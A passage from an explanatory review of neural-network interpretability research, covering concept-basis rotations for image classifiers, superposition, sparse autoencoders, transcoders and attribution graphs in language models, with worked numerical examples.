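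The maximum-margin loss is 1/M, so minimising it increases M and makes the slope more gradual. A patch that lies 0.3 beyond the threshold gets an output of 0.95 with M = 0.1, but only 0.57 with M = 1. With a large M, the detectors can therefore give outputs near 0 or 1 only if most patches lie far from the thresholds, so the search has to find directions along which the activations separate clearly.

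The search starts at the neuron axes and rotates away from them. Doumanoglou and colleagues chose most of the four loss weights by intuition, giving the maximum-activation loss more weight than the sparsity loss. Without the inactive-classifier loss, the new basis matched human labels much worse overall than the neurons did, so sparsity alone was not enough to find interpretable directions.

### Scores against neurons and labelled directions

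Doumanoglou and colleagues found the directions without labels, then used labels from the Broden collection to measure how well the basis matched human concepts. They gave each detector the label whose regions it outlined best on one part of Broden, as Bau and colleagues had done for neurons. They then computed the detector's intersection over union (IoU) with that label on another part.

Their first score, S1, counts the detectors whose IoU exceeds a threshold and averages this count over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Since a detector with an IoU of 0.3 counts at 30% of the thresholds, S1 is the sum of all the IoUs. The second score, S2, counts each label once, so it is the sum of each label's best IoU. Suppose a basis has two detectors for "car", with IoUs of 0.3 and 0.2, and one for "sky" with 0.25. Then S1 is 0.75 and S2 is 0.55.

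Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens (2024), in *Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers*, report both scores for the last convolutional layer of two classifiers, ResNet18, trained to recognise scenes, and VGG16, trained on ImageNet:

| Network | Score | Neuron basis | 2023 rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | S1 | 35.5 | 60.9 |
| ResNet18 | S2 | 18.3 | 28.4 |
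| VGG16 | S1 | 34.7 | 47.6 |
| VGG16 | S2 | 11.9 | 11.7 |

The rotation clearly improved S1 on both networks, but S2 only on ResNet18. On VGG16, the individual detectors improved, but together they covered human concepts no better. Averaged over the 512 detectors, the IoU on ResNet18 rose from 0.07 to 0.12, a large relative gain, though the detectors still matched concepts only loosely.

The rotation did not raise ResNet18's score on Bau's older measure, which counts the distinct concepts that at least one detector outlines with an IoU above 0.04. Summed over all categories, the figures in the 2024 paper give 201 concepts for both the neurons and the rotation, though the rotation found more objects and materials and fewer scenes. The rise in S2 must therefore have come mostly from closer matches.

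In 2023, Doumanoglou and colleagues compared their rotation with Interpretable Basis Decomposition, whose 660 directions come from classifiers for labelled objects and parts. They used only object and part labels for this comparison. The rotation scored significantly higher than the labelled directions on S1 for both ResNet18 and VGG16, while the labelled directions scored significantly higher on S2, with the larger gap on ResNet18. On VGG16, even the neurons scored higher than the labelled directions on S1.

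Duplicated labels explain much of this. The labelled directions all have different labels, so S1 and S2 are equal for that set. In the rotation, several detectors often share a label, and all of them add to S1 but only the best adds to S2. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that the network may represent one concept along several directions, which a method with one direction per label can't find. This would fit Vielhaben's idea that concepts occupy subspaces. But the duplicates could also come from the scoring, because a detector for front wheels and one for rear wheels would both get the label "wheel" if Broden has no finer one. The scoring also favours detectors found without labels, because each gets the label that fits it best, while a labelled detector has to match the concept it was trained for.

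Doumanoglou and colleagues also used the labelled directions to check their assumption that the basis directions are perpendicular. The labelled directions were learned without that constraint, and 660 directions in 512 dimensions can't all be perpendicular to each other. Still, the average angle between two of them was 85.67 degrees on ResNet18 (standard deviation 3.77) and 88.23 degrees on VGG16 (standard deviation 2.84), which the researchers took as support for their assumption.

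This is weak support, because random directions would look much the same. In 512 dimensions, the angle between two random directions averages 90 degrees, with a standard deviation of about 2.5. The smallest angles are more informative. Among the roughly 217,000 pairs, the minimum was 45.5 degrees on ResNet18 and 57.7 on VGG16, whereas random directions would almost never be less than 75 degrees apart. Some labelled concepts therefore have directions that are far from perpendicular, and a rotation can't give each of them its own axis.

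### Using the network's predictions in the search

The 2023 search uses only the activations of one layer and no information about what the rest of the network does with them. It could therefore find a direction that sorts patches neatly but has no effect on the output, like the unused neuron in the earlier example about stripes. Doumanoglou and colleagues added a fifth loss in 2024 to try to prevent this.

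For each patch, the program finds the detectors that fire and moves the activation backwards along their directions until it reaches their thresholds. If a patch scores 2 on a detector with a threshold of 0.5, the program moves it back by 1.5. This barely affects detectors that didn't fire. The program then runs the rest of the network on the altered activations and measures the entropy of the predicted class probabilities. Higher entropy lowers the loss, so the search favours directions whose removal makes the network's predictions less certain. The reasoning is that if a network classifies a scene as a park because of its people, trees and benches, removing all three should leave no class with a high probability.

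With this loss, S1 on ResNet18 rose from 60.9 to 69.4 and S2 from 28.4 to 31.5. The gains on VGG16 were small, with S1 rising from 47.6 to 49.0 and S2 from 11.7 to 12.1. The headline figure of 45.8% is the largest of the six gains. It is the increase in S2, from 18.5 to 26.9, on a ResNet50 trained to recognise actions in short videos. S1 on that network rose by only 5.6%.

Doumanoglou and colleagues used human labels to tune the weights of the losses on ResNet18 and VGG16, so those two tests were not fully unsupervised. For ResNet50 they kept the ResNet18 settings without further tuning, as someone without labels would have to do, which counts in favour of that result.

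The other reason is the kind of concept the new loss found. On ResNet50, it found 1,082 detectors for actions, compared with 140 under the 2023 method, and these covered 120 different actions instead of 73. Doumanoglou and colleagues consider this plausible for a network trained to recognise actions, but a direction for "swimming" is of limited use in explaining why the network answered "swimming". The detectors for objects, which could show what evidence the network used, covered 44 different objects, up from 39.

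### Separate directions for writing and reading

A rotation uses one vector as both the encoding and the decoding direction of a concept, which fails for boat and sky because they are not perpendicular. A patch with 2 units of boat and 1 of sky has the activation

2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)

Its inner product with boat's encoding direction, (1, 0), is 2.6 rather than 2, because sky contributes 0.6. To measure the amount of boat without sky's contribution, we need a vector whose inner product is 1 with (1, 0) and 0 with (0.6, 0.8). The only such vector is (1, −0.75), which gives 2.6 − 0.6 = 2. The corresponding vector for sky is (0, 1.25), which gives 1.

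The two decoding directions are 127 degrees apart, and the encoding directions are 53 degrees apart. Neither pair is perpendicular, so no rotation contains either one. This undermines the 2023 argument that detectors for independent concepts must be perpendicular. Even if boat and sky varied independently here, the clean detectors would not be at right angles, because their angle depends on how the network encodes the concepts.

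Moving the activation along one concept's decoding direction can also change the readings for other concepts, as in the earlier objection to TCAV. Adding boat's decoding direction, (1, −0.75), raises the reading for boat by 1.56 but lowers the one for sky by 0.94.

In 2025, Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore gave up the rotation and learned a pair of directions for each concept. They find the decoding directions much as before, by looking for a set of detectors of which only a few fire on each patch, but they no longer restrict the angles between the directions. Another loss penalises detectors that fire on too many patches. Several of the training aims conflict, since it is hard to get both confident detectors and wide margins. The method therefore keeps most of the losses below fixed limits and minimises the rest, instead of weighting them all.

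For the encoding direction, they adapt a formula from earlier work by Haufe, Kindermans and others. If z is a detector's reading of the activation x, the estimate is

s = cov(x, z) / var(z)

The formula gives the average change in the activation that goes with a one-unit change in the reading. Anything that varies independently of the concept cancels out. But concepts in a photograph often exclude each other. If every patch contains either one unit of boat or one of sky, more boat always means less sky, and the formula gives (1, 0) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.8), which is the direction from sky to boat. Doumanoglou and colleagues avoid this by using only the patches in which the detector has found the concept. They assume that among patches that all show boats to some degree, the amounts of other concepts are independent of the amount of boat. This is a milder assumption than independence over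 all patches, but it may not always hold, because a larger boat may leave less room for water.

A second loss penalises any decoding direction that is not perpendicular to the other concepts' encoding directions. The same condition produced (1, −0.75). To read only its own concept, a decoding direction would also have to ignore everything in the activation that belongs to no concept, which Doumanoglou and colleagues call distractors. They don't estimate the distractors and rely on the link to the network's predictions to keep the directions useful.

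That link has changed since 2024. The program now moves each patch to a point where every detector is exactly at its threshold, including the detectors that didn't fire, and the loss again rewards uncertain predictions. In one version, it may move the activation only along the encoding directions. With thresholds of 0.5 for boat and sky, the patch (2.6, 0.8) would lose 1.5 units of boat and 0.5 of sky:

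(2.6, 0.8) − 1.5 × (1, 0) − 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, 0.4)

The assumption is that a network's prediction should be uncertain when the evidence about every concept is ambiguous. This may not hold, because a network could have a default answer for pictures in which it recognises nothing.

The same point can serve as a baseline for explaining a single prediction. If a class has the weight vector (1, −0.5), its score is 2.2 for the original patch and 0.6 for the ambiguous one. One unit of boat adds 1 to the score, the inner product of the class vector with (1, 0), and one unit of sky adds 0.2. Of the 1.6 difference between the scores, 1.5 comes from boat and 0.1 from sky. In a real network, the breakdown also includes a correction for imperfect learning and a residual that the concepts don't explain. As in Interpretable Basis Decomposition, one can draw each concept's contribution as a heatmap,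 but here a concept can also count against a class.

Nobody knows the true directions in a trained network, so Doumanoglou and colleagues also tested the method on synthetic data with known directions. The data had three concepts and three classes of image. Each class was defined by a different pair of concepts, and each image consisted of two patches. The method recovered the true encoding and decoding directions. In the 2026 journal version, they limit this claim to "controlled, toy settings with synthetic data". Success with three concepts is only modest evidence that the method works on a layer that may contain hundreds.

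For real networks, the evidence is again mainly how well the detectors match human labels. The new link to the predictions improved on the 2024 version in three of four cases, by up to 22.56%, and the method often scored substantially better than PCA and NMF. None of these experiments used more concepts than dimensions. Doumanoglou and colleagues left a systematic comparison with sparse autoencoders for later work. Sparse autoencoders learn many more directions than the layer has neurons.

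## How superposition led to sparse dictionaries, 2022 to 2024

Rotating the axes of a layer with 512 neurons still leaves 512 axes, so at most 512 concepts can have an axis of their own. Fong and Vedaldi had already argued that complex scenes contain more concepts than a layer has filters, and the shortage is more obvious in language models. These models can continue a sentence about a minor public figure, although *Toy Models of Superposition* estimates that such a person comes up less than once in a million tokens. A layer has far too few axes to give every such person, place and phrase its own.

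Individual neurons in language models also seem to represent several unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Similarly, a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and car fronts.

According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. A space of D dimensions has at most D exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with D. Because these directions overlap slightly, an active feature also produces a small reading along the directions of the others, which is called interference. Interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent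 from most inputs, since few of them are then active together. Arora and colleagues had already suggested something similar for words with several meanings, whose vectors might be sums of one vector per meaning.

### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case has three features in a layer of two neurons. We give them directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

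The inner product of any two is −0.5. To read the features, we take the inner product of the activation with each direction and apply a ReLU:

| Active features | Activation | Inner products | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it, so the reading is exact. When two are active, each is read at half its true value, and when three are active, they cancel out.

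Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each is present with probability p, independently of the others, and always has the value 1. Two features are active with probability 3p²(1 − p), which gives a total squared error of 0.5, and all three are active with probability p³, which gives an error of 3. The expected error is therefore

0.5 × 3p²(1 − p) + 3p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

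The alternative is to give two features perpendicular directions and drop the third, always guessing its average value, p. The expected error is p(1 − p). If p is 0.1, the triangle has an error of 0.0165 and the alternative 0.09. If p is 0.5, the triangle is worse, with an error of 0.56 against 0.25. The errors are equal at p = 1/3.

### Networks trained on known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Elhage and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers behind *Toy Models of Superposition*, invented some and tested whether training would produce arrangements like the triangle. Each artificial input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild it:

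h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

loss = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Column i of W is the direction of feature i, and Iᵢ is the importance the experimenters assign to that feature. Training can set W and b to any values.

Without the ReLU, the network always keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, however sparse they are. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. In one experiment, the network had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were always active, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the other three. At a sparsity of 80%, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, all five formed a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then only 72 degrees apart, so some interference is positive and the ReLU alone can't remove it. The network learned a slightly negative b, which cuts off small positive readings.

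To measure how much room a feature gets, Elhage and colleagues divide the squared length of its direction by the total squared projection of all the features onto that direction:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. In the triangle each feature scores 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, in an opposite pair 1/2, and in a pentagon 2/5. When they trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at these values and a few others, such as the 3/4 of a tetrahedron. The network had divided its 30 dimensions among many small, mutually perpendicular shapes.

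The changes between arrangements were abrupt. As one of the five features in a pentagon became rarer, the other four at first moved towards it, then formed two opposite pairs without it. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) later trained similar models on 1,000 features of unequal frequency. Most directions again had a length near 0 or near 1, and frequent features were more likely to be represented.

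Networks can also compute in superposition. In another experiment, a network with 40 neurons had to output the absolute values of 100 features. If each neuron served only one feature, each absolute value would take two neurons, so 40 neurons would be enough for 20 features. When the inputs were sufficiently sparse, the network handled more features than it had neurons, with some loss of accuracy. Many of its neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Such a neuron appears to have a single meaning if you look only at its strongest activations, but its weaker activations come from a mix of features.

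These experiments prove that training can produce superposition, but their artificial features were independent of one another, unlike features of real text. Elhage and colleagues thought the neat geometry might be specific to their toy models. Polysemantic neurons in real networks are also weaker evidence for superposition than they seem, because a neuron can be polysemantic without it. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model predicts that feature's next word perfectly and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always guesses between two words, but the average loss falls to ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training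 favours the polysemantic neuron.

*Toy Models of Superposition* had proposed training networks without superposition as one remedy. Bricken and colleagues tried this, even allowing only one neuron to fire at a time, but the neurons still had mixed meanings. They then turned to another remedy, leaving the network unchanged and searching after training for a dictionary with more directions than dimensions.

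### The sparse autoencoder

The method descends from sparse coding in neuroscience. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field modelled small patches of natural photographs as sums of a few components from a learned set. The components came out as short edges at particular positions and angles, similar to what many cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. Applied to a network's activations, the same idea, also called dictionary learning, is to write each activation vector x as

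x ≈ x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

where the dᵢ are the dictionary's directions and the fᵢ say how much of each feature is present. The search minimises, on average over many activations,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

with every fᵢ at least 0 and every dᵢ of length 1. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, stands in for the number of active features, which is hard to minimise directly because it changes in jumps. Without the rule about length, a program could halve every fᵢ and double every dᵢ, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

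An overcomplete dictionary needs a rule for choosing between descriptions, and the penalty supplies it. In the earlier example with car, red and sky, the activation (0, 1) could be written as either 0.6 of "car" plus 0.8 of "red" or 1 of "sky". Both reconstruct it exactly, but the penalty is 1.4λ for the first and only λ for the second.

Classical sparse coding has to solve a separate optimisation problem to find the fᵢ for each activation. A sparse autoencoder replaces this with a single layer of neurons, the encoder, followed by a linear decoder:

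f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b

The columns of W_d are the directions dᵢ. For the triangle above, an encoder with rows d₁, d₂ and d₃ and no constants computes the readings in the table. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder using activations collected from the network, whose weights stay fixed, and needs no labels. Doumanoglou and colleagues use the opposite names, calling the encoder's rows "decoding directions" and the decoder's columns "encoding directions".

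Bricken and colleagues preferred this simple encoder because it can process billions of activations and is much like one of the network's own layers. A more powerful search might find features that the network itself cannot read, since recovering sparse features exactly is computationally intractable in general.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how much of each feature is present. Suppose an activation contains 2 units of a single feature and the dictionary has exactly the right direction. Minimising (2 − f)² + λf gives the estimate f = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the estimate is 1.8, and it is zero for a feature present in an amount below 0.2. This shrinkage makes the reconstruction worse than the dictionary allows.

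Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) by using a TopK activation function. TopK keeps the k largest values in f and sets the others to zero, so no penalty is necessary and the user chooses the number of active features instead of searching for a suitable λ. To compare activation functions, Gao and colleagues ran the language model on the reconstructed activations and measured how well it predicted text. On GPT-4 with 128 active features, TopK gave better predictions than the alternatives at the same reconstruction error, although the researchers were less confident about these runs than about those on the much smaller GPT-2.

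With a fixed k, every token uses the same number of features, whether the text is simple or complicated. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch instead. For a batch of 1,000 tokens and k = 64, the autoencoder keeps the 64,000 largest values, so one token may use 100 features if others use fewer. This consistently improved reconstruction on GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma 2 2B. It performed about as well as JumpReLU, a variant that sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold.

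The choice of activation function also affects how people can use the features after training. Under TopK, a feature may be active on one token and not on another only because stronger features displaced it. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) trained an autoencoder with TopK but switched to JumpReLU to classify text, so that each feature could be computed independently of the rest.

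### The first dictionaries for language models

Most language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers that move information between tokens and layers of ordinary neurons. Bricken and colleagues took the simplest version, with a single layer of 512 neurons, and trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activation vectors. They built dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features and studied one with 4,096 in the most detail.

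One of its features responds to Arabic script, which accounts for 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No neuron does the same job, and the one with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. This is a useful check because the autoencoder is trained only on the activations, without information about their effect on the output.

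Bricken and colleagues had picked this feature because it was easy to test. To find out whether it was typical, one of them scored 162 features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activity instead of only the strongest. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't guess what it represented, while the median feature scored 12, and anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. The sample was small and the judge was an author, but the gap is very large.

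They also repeated the procedure on a second transformer that differed only in its random starting weights. Half of the features had a counterpart there whose activity correlated with theirs at 0.72 or more, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The Arabic features in the two models correlated at 0.91. This suggests that the features aren't accidents of one training run, though they could still reflect the text both models were trained on. As a control, the researchers shuffled the trained weights and trained a dictionary on the result. Inspecting its features, they found that many responded to a single token, and they could make little sense of the others. Systematic comparisons with random networks and simpler methods came in 2025 and 2026.

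In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) independently reached a similar conclusion for models with several layers. Their features scored as more interpretable than those found by comparable methods, and let them locate the parts responsible for a given behaviour in finer detail. Training the dictionaries took orders of magnitude less computation than training the models.

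Both teams hoped eventually to list all of a model's features. Researchers could use a complete list to rule out dangerous behaviour; Cunningham and colleagues call this enumerative safety. Elhage and colleagues had already noted that a model with knowledge of the world will have features for deception, so the absence of such features isn't a realistic test. Researchers would instead have to show that those features play no part in certain computations.

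### Labels written by another model

People can't read through examples for thousands of features, let alone millions. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to automate the work in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), and researchers soon applied it to dictionary features. It has three steps:

1. A large language model receives passages of text, with the feature's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation, such as "text in Arabic script".
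2. A model receives the explanation and new passages, without the activations, and predicts the activation on each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Bricken and colleagues scored predicted activations with a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values. If the real activations on four tokens are 0, 2, 5 and 9, and the predictions are 1, 0, 4 and 10, the first two predictions are in the wrong order and the others are right, so the score is 0.8. If the model predicts the same value for every token, the correlation is undefined and they set the score to 0.

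The choice of passages matters a great deal. Bills and colleagues used a mix of random passages and those with the highest activations. A sparse feature is inactive on most random text, so this mainly tests whether the explanation distinguishes strong activations from none. The label "non-English text" might score well for the Arabic feature on such a test, since most random passages would be English. Bricken and colleagues therefore drew half of their 60 short passages per feature from across the feature's range of activity. Claude, Anthropic's language model, still predicted the activations of features significantly better than those of neurons.

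The explanations describe when a feature is active, not how it affects the model's output. In a separate test, Claude used the same explanations to judge which tokens a feature or neuron makes more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. Both figures are averages, so many features could still have explanations that are little help in predicting their effects.

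### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In May 2024, eight months after the one-layer experiment, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They used activations from the middle of the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. No activation function acts on the vector's individual entries, so its axes have no special status and it has no neurons to interpret.

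They trained dictionaries of 1, 4 and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to flattery, including separate ones for sincere-sounding and sarcastic praise. Many responded to the same subject in several languages and in images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. Amplifying a feature changed the model's answers accordingly. A few weeks later, Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4.

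The method persuaded people because it still worked on models this large, where a technique that depended on the simplicity of a one-layer transformer would have failed. But much of the added capacity went unused. A feature is dead if it stays inactive over a large sample, typically 10 million tokens, and the share of dead features in Claude's dictionaries rose from about 2% in the smallest to about 65% in the largest. Bricken and colleagues had reset the weights of dead features during training to match activations that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. Gao and colleagues added a second loss that trains dead features to predict the remaining error, which revived almost all of them.

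### The part the dictionary leaves out

Bricken and colleagues measured how much of a layer their dictionary captured by replacing the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions. This made the model's predictions worse by 21% as much as setting the layer's output to zero would have, so the dictionary recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. Another dictionary, with 131,072 features, recovered 94.5%.

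Such percentages can make a dictionary look better than it is, because a few common features account for much of a model's performance and many rare ones account for the rest. When Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on activations reconstructed by their largest dictionary, it predicted only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. What the dictionary misses has no labels, and it may include the rare behaviour that a safety researcher is looking for.

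Features that nobody understands also count toward the measure. A stricter test would replace each activation with the value that a language model predicts from the feature's label. Bricken and colleagues estimated that this would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 at 2023 prices for 100,000 features on one 4,096-token text, and a proper test would need many texts.

### Splitting, absorption and the size of the dictionary

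The features in a dictionary depend on its size. In Bricken's dictionary of 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three base64 features, and the one with 16,384 had many more, an effect called feature splitting. Of the three, one preferred letters and another digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they found that it responded to base64 that encodes ordinary readable text. A list of concepts written in advance would probably have missed that distinction, so not needing such a list is an advantage of the method. But in one of the larger dictionaries, over a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

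In a related problem, which Chanin and colleagues named feature absorption in 2024, features that seem general fail to activate on some of the cases they appear to cover. For instance, a feature for words starting with S may not activate on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead. Anyone who used the general feature as a detector would miss such words without knowing it.

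The sparsity penalty is enough to produce this. Suppose "dog" adds (1, 0) to the activation and being a labrador adds a further (0, 1), so a labrador gives (1, 1). A dictionary with those two directions needs 1 unit of each, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature along (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs the same activation with 1.41 units, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The penalty is therefore lower when the dictionary has a "labrador" feature that includes the dog direction and a "dog" feature that does not activate on labradors. With room for more features, poodles and terriers get their own in the same way, until there is no feature left for dogs in general.

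Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves more generally that if one feature is active only when another is, the best dictionary can't contain both, whatever the angle between them, unless they point in the same direction. So if a dictionary has features for dog breeds but no general "dog" feature, that isn't evidence that the network lacks one. The proof applies to ideal sparse coding, not to any particular encoder, but Dorrell also tested an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 Small. Among 3,700 features, no pair broke his conditions on text like the autoencoder's training data, but some did on French, German and computer code.

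Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that splitting would eventually stop once a dictionary was large enough to find an ideal set of features. Smaller dictionaries would then summarize that set, and the exact size would matter less. Dorrell's analysis contradicts this for the standard penalty. Whenever two features are active on the same activation, replacing them with one feature that points straight at that activation would reduce the penalty. An optimal dictionary of unlimited size can therefore represent individual examples instead of general concepts, with a separate feature for each activation in the training data except where several lie along the same line from the constant b.

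Researchers therefore have to choose the dictionary's size using something other than the training objective. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure to guide them, such as the total information needed to describe both the dictionary and the data, but it did not generally track how interpretable the features seemed. They instead combined the reconstruction error, counts of how often features fire, and their own inspection. Researchers who choose 4,096 features will get a different list from the same layer than those who choose 131,072, and a lower reconstruction error for the longer list doesn't establish that its features are the ones the network uses.

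## From lists of features to accounts of computation, 2024 to 2026

Even a dictionary with exactly the right features would only list what a layer contains. It might show that a "Texas" feature is active when a language model is about to write "Austin", but not what activated the feature or whether it affected the answer. To find out, researchers have to trace the effects of features from layer to layer, through the network's non-linear neurons.

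### Transcoders

In a transformer, those neurons are grouped in blocks called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). Each block reads the residual stream, passes it through a wide layer of neurons and adds the result back. One could train a sparse autoencoder on each side of a block, but the connections between the two sets of features would vary with the input. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(p + q − 1), where p and q are the amounts of two earlier features. Raising p from 0 to 1 has no effect if q is 0, but adds 1 to the neuron's output if q is 1. A connection found on one prompt may therefore be absent on the next, and a feature in a real model can depend on many such neurons.

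Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, got around this by replacing the whole block with a sparse imitation, called a transcoder. From the block's input x, it computes

z = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

T(x) = W_d z + b_d

and training minimises

‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

A transcoder is a sparse autoencoder trained to produce a block's output instead of reconstructing its input. Each feature works like a small rule. Its encoder vector eᵢ, a row of Wₑ, determines when the feature is active, and its decoder vector dᵢ, a column of W_d, is what the feature adds to the residual stream.

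The direct contribution of feature i to feature j in a later block, at the same token, is

zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Only the first factor depends on the input. If dᵢ = (0.6, 0.8) and eⱼ = (1, 0.5), the second factor is 1 on every prompt. When feature i has an activation of 3, it adds 3 to feature j's sum before the ReLU, and when inactive it adds nothing. The same calculation shows which words activate a feature directly. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the top word fragments included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which are endings of mostly Polish surnames.

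To test whether these connections are informative, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what some features respond to without seeing any of the text. Hiding the text kept them from picking out connections to fit examples they had already read. For one feature in the ninth layer, they knew only the positions in the dataset where it was strongly active. Tracing the connections backwards from one such position, they found a semicolon at the current token, and a year, a surname and an opening bracket at earlier ones. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons inside academic citations, and the text confirmed this when they looked. But they did fewer than ten of these studies and wanted more systematic evidence.

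Transcoders performed about as well as sparse autoencoders. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, a small open language model, 41 of 50 transcoder features seemed interpretable, against 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder. Models also predicted text at least as well with transcoders as with sparse autoencoders, although the researchers had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders.

An imitation may get the right output by the wrong steps, or miss something. Dunefsky and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the next two digits should be above 37. A handful of transcoder features in one block recovered most of the model's performance, and many more neurons were needed to match them. Yet the full transcoder did worse than the original block, and adding one feature made performance drop sharply.

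### Attribution graphs

With a separate transcoder for every block, an explanation can become a long chain of features that all mean the same thing. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one path ran through seven features in a row for Copenhagen. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, shortened such chains with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer but can write to the output of that block and every later one:

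ŷ at layer ℓ = Σ (decoder from layer k to layer ℓ) × (features at layer k), for all k ≤ ℓ

They trained one with 10 million features on an 18-layer model and one with 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. To explain one output on one prompt, they proceed as follows:

1. Replace all the MLP blocks with the transcoder's features.
2. Add back, at each layer and token, the difference between the real output and the reconstruction. These corrections are called error nodes.
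3. Hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from the others, and the factors that rescale the residual stream. Everything between two features is now linear.
4. Draw an arrow from each active feature to every later one it affects, with a strength equal to its activation times the connecting weight. The arrows into a feature add up to its value before the activation function.
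5. Remove the nodes and arrows that matter least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and 80% of the explained behaviour.
6. Group features with similar roles by hand.

Without the corrections in step 2, the 18-layer model's replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts where the original's prediction was wrong or very confident. With the corrections, the outputs match exactly only because the error nodes supply whatever the replacement misses.

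Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could have computed the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that skips the Texas step.

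The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the real model after settling the labels and groups. When they set the Dallas features to a negative multiple of their normal value, the Texas features became weaker, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

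Suppressing features might change the answer by damaging the model, so a swap is a better test. The researchers identified features for California using the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that answer. However, the swap doesn't measure how much the model relies on the Texas step without intervention, and some swaps needed unusually strong changes, particularly when the replacement was not a US state.

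Part of the agreement between graph and model in such experiments is automatic. The technique holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

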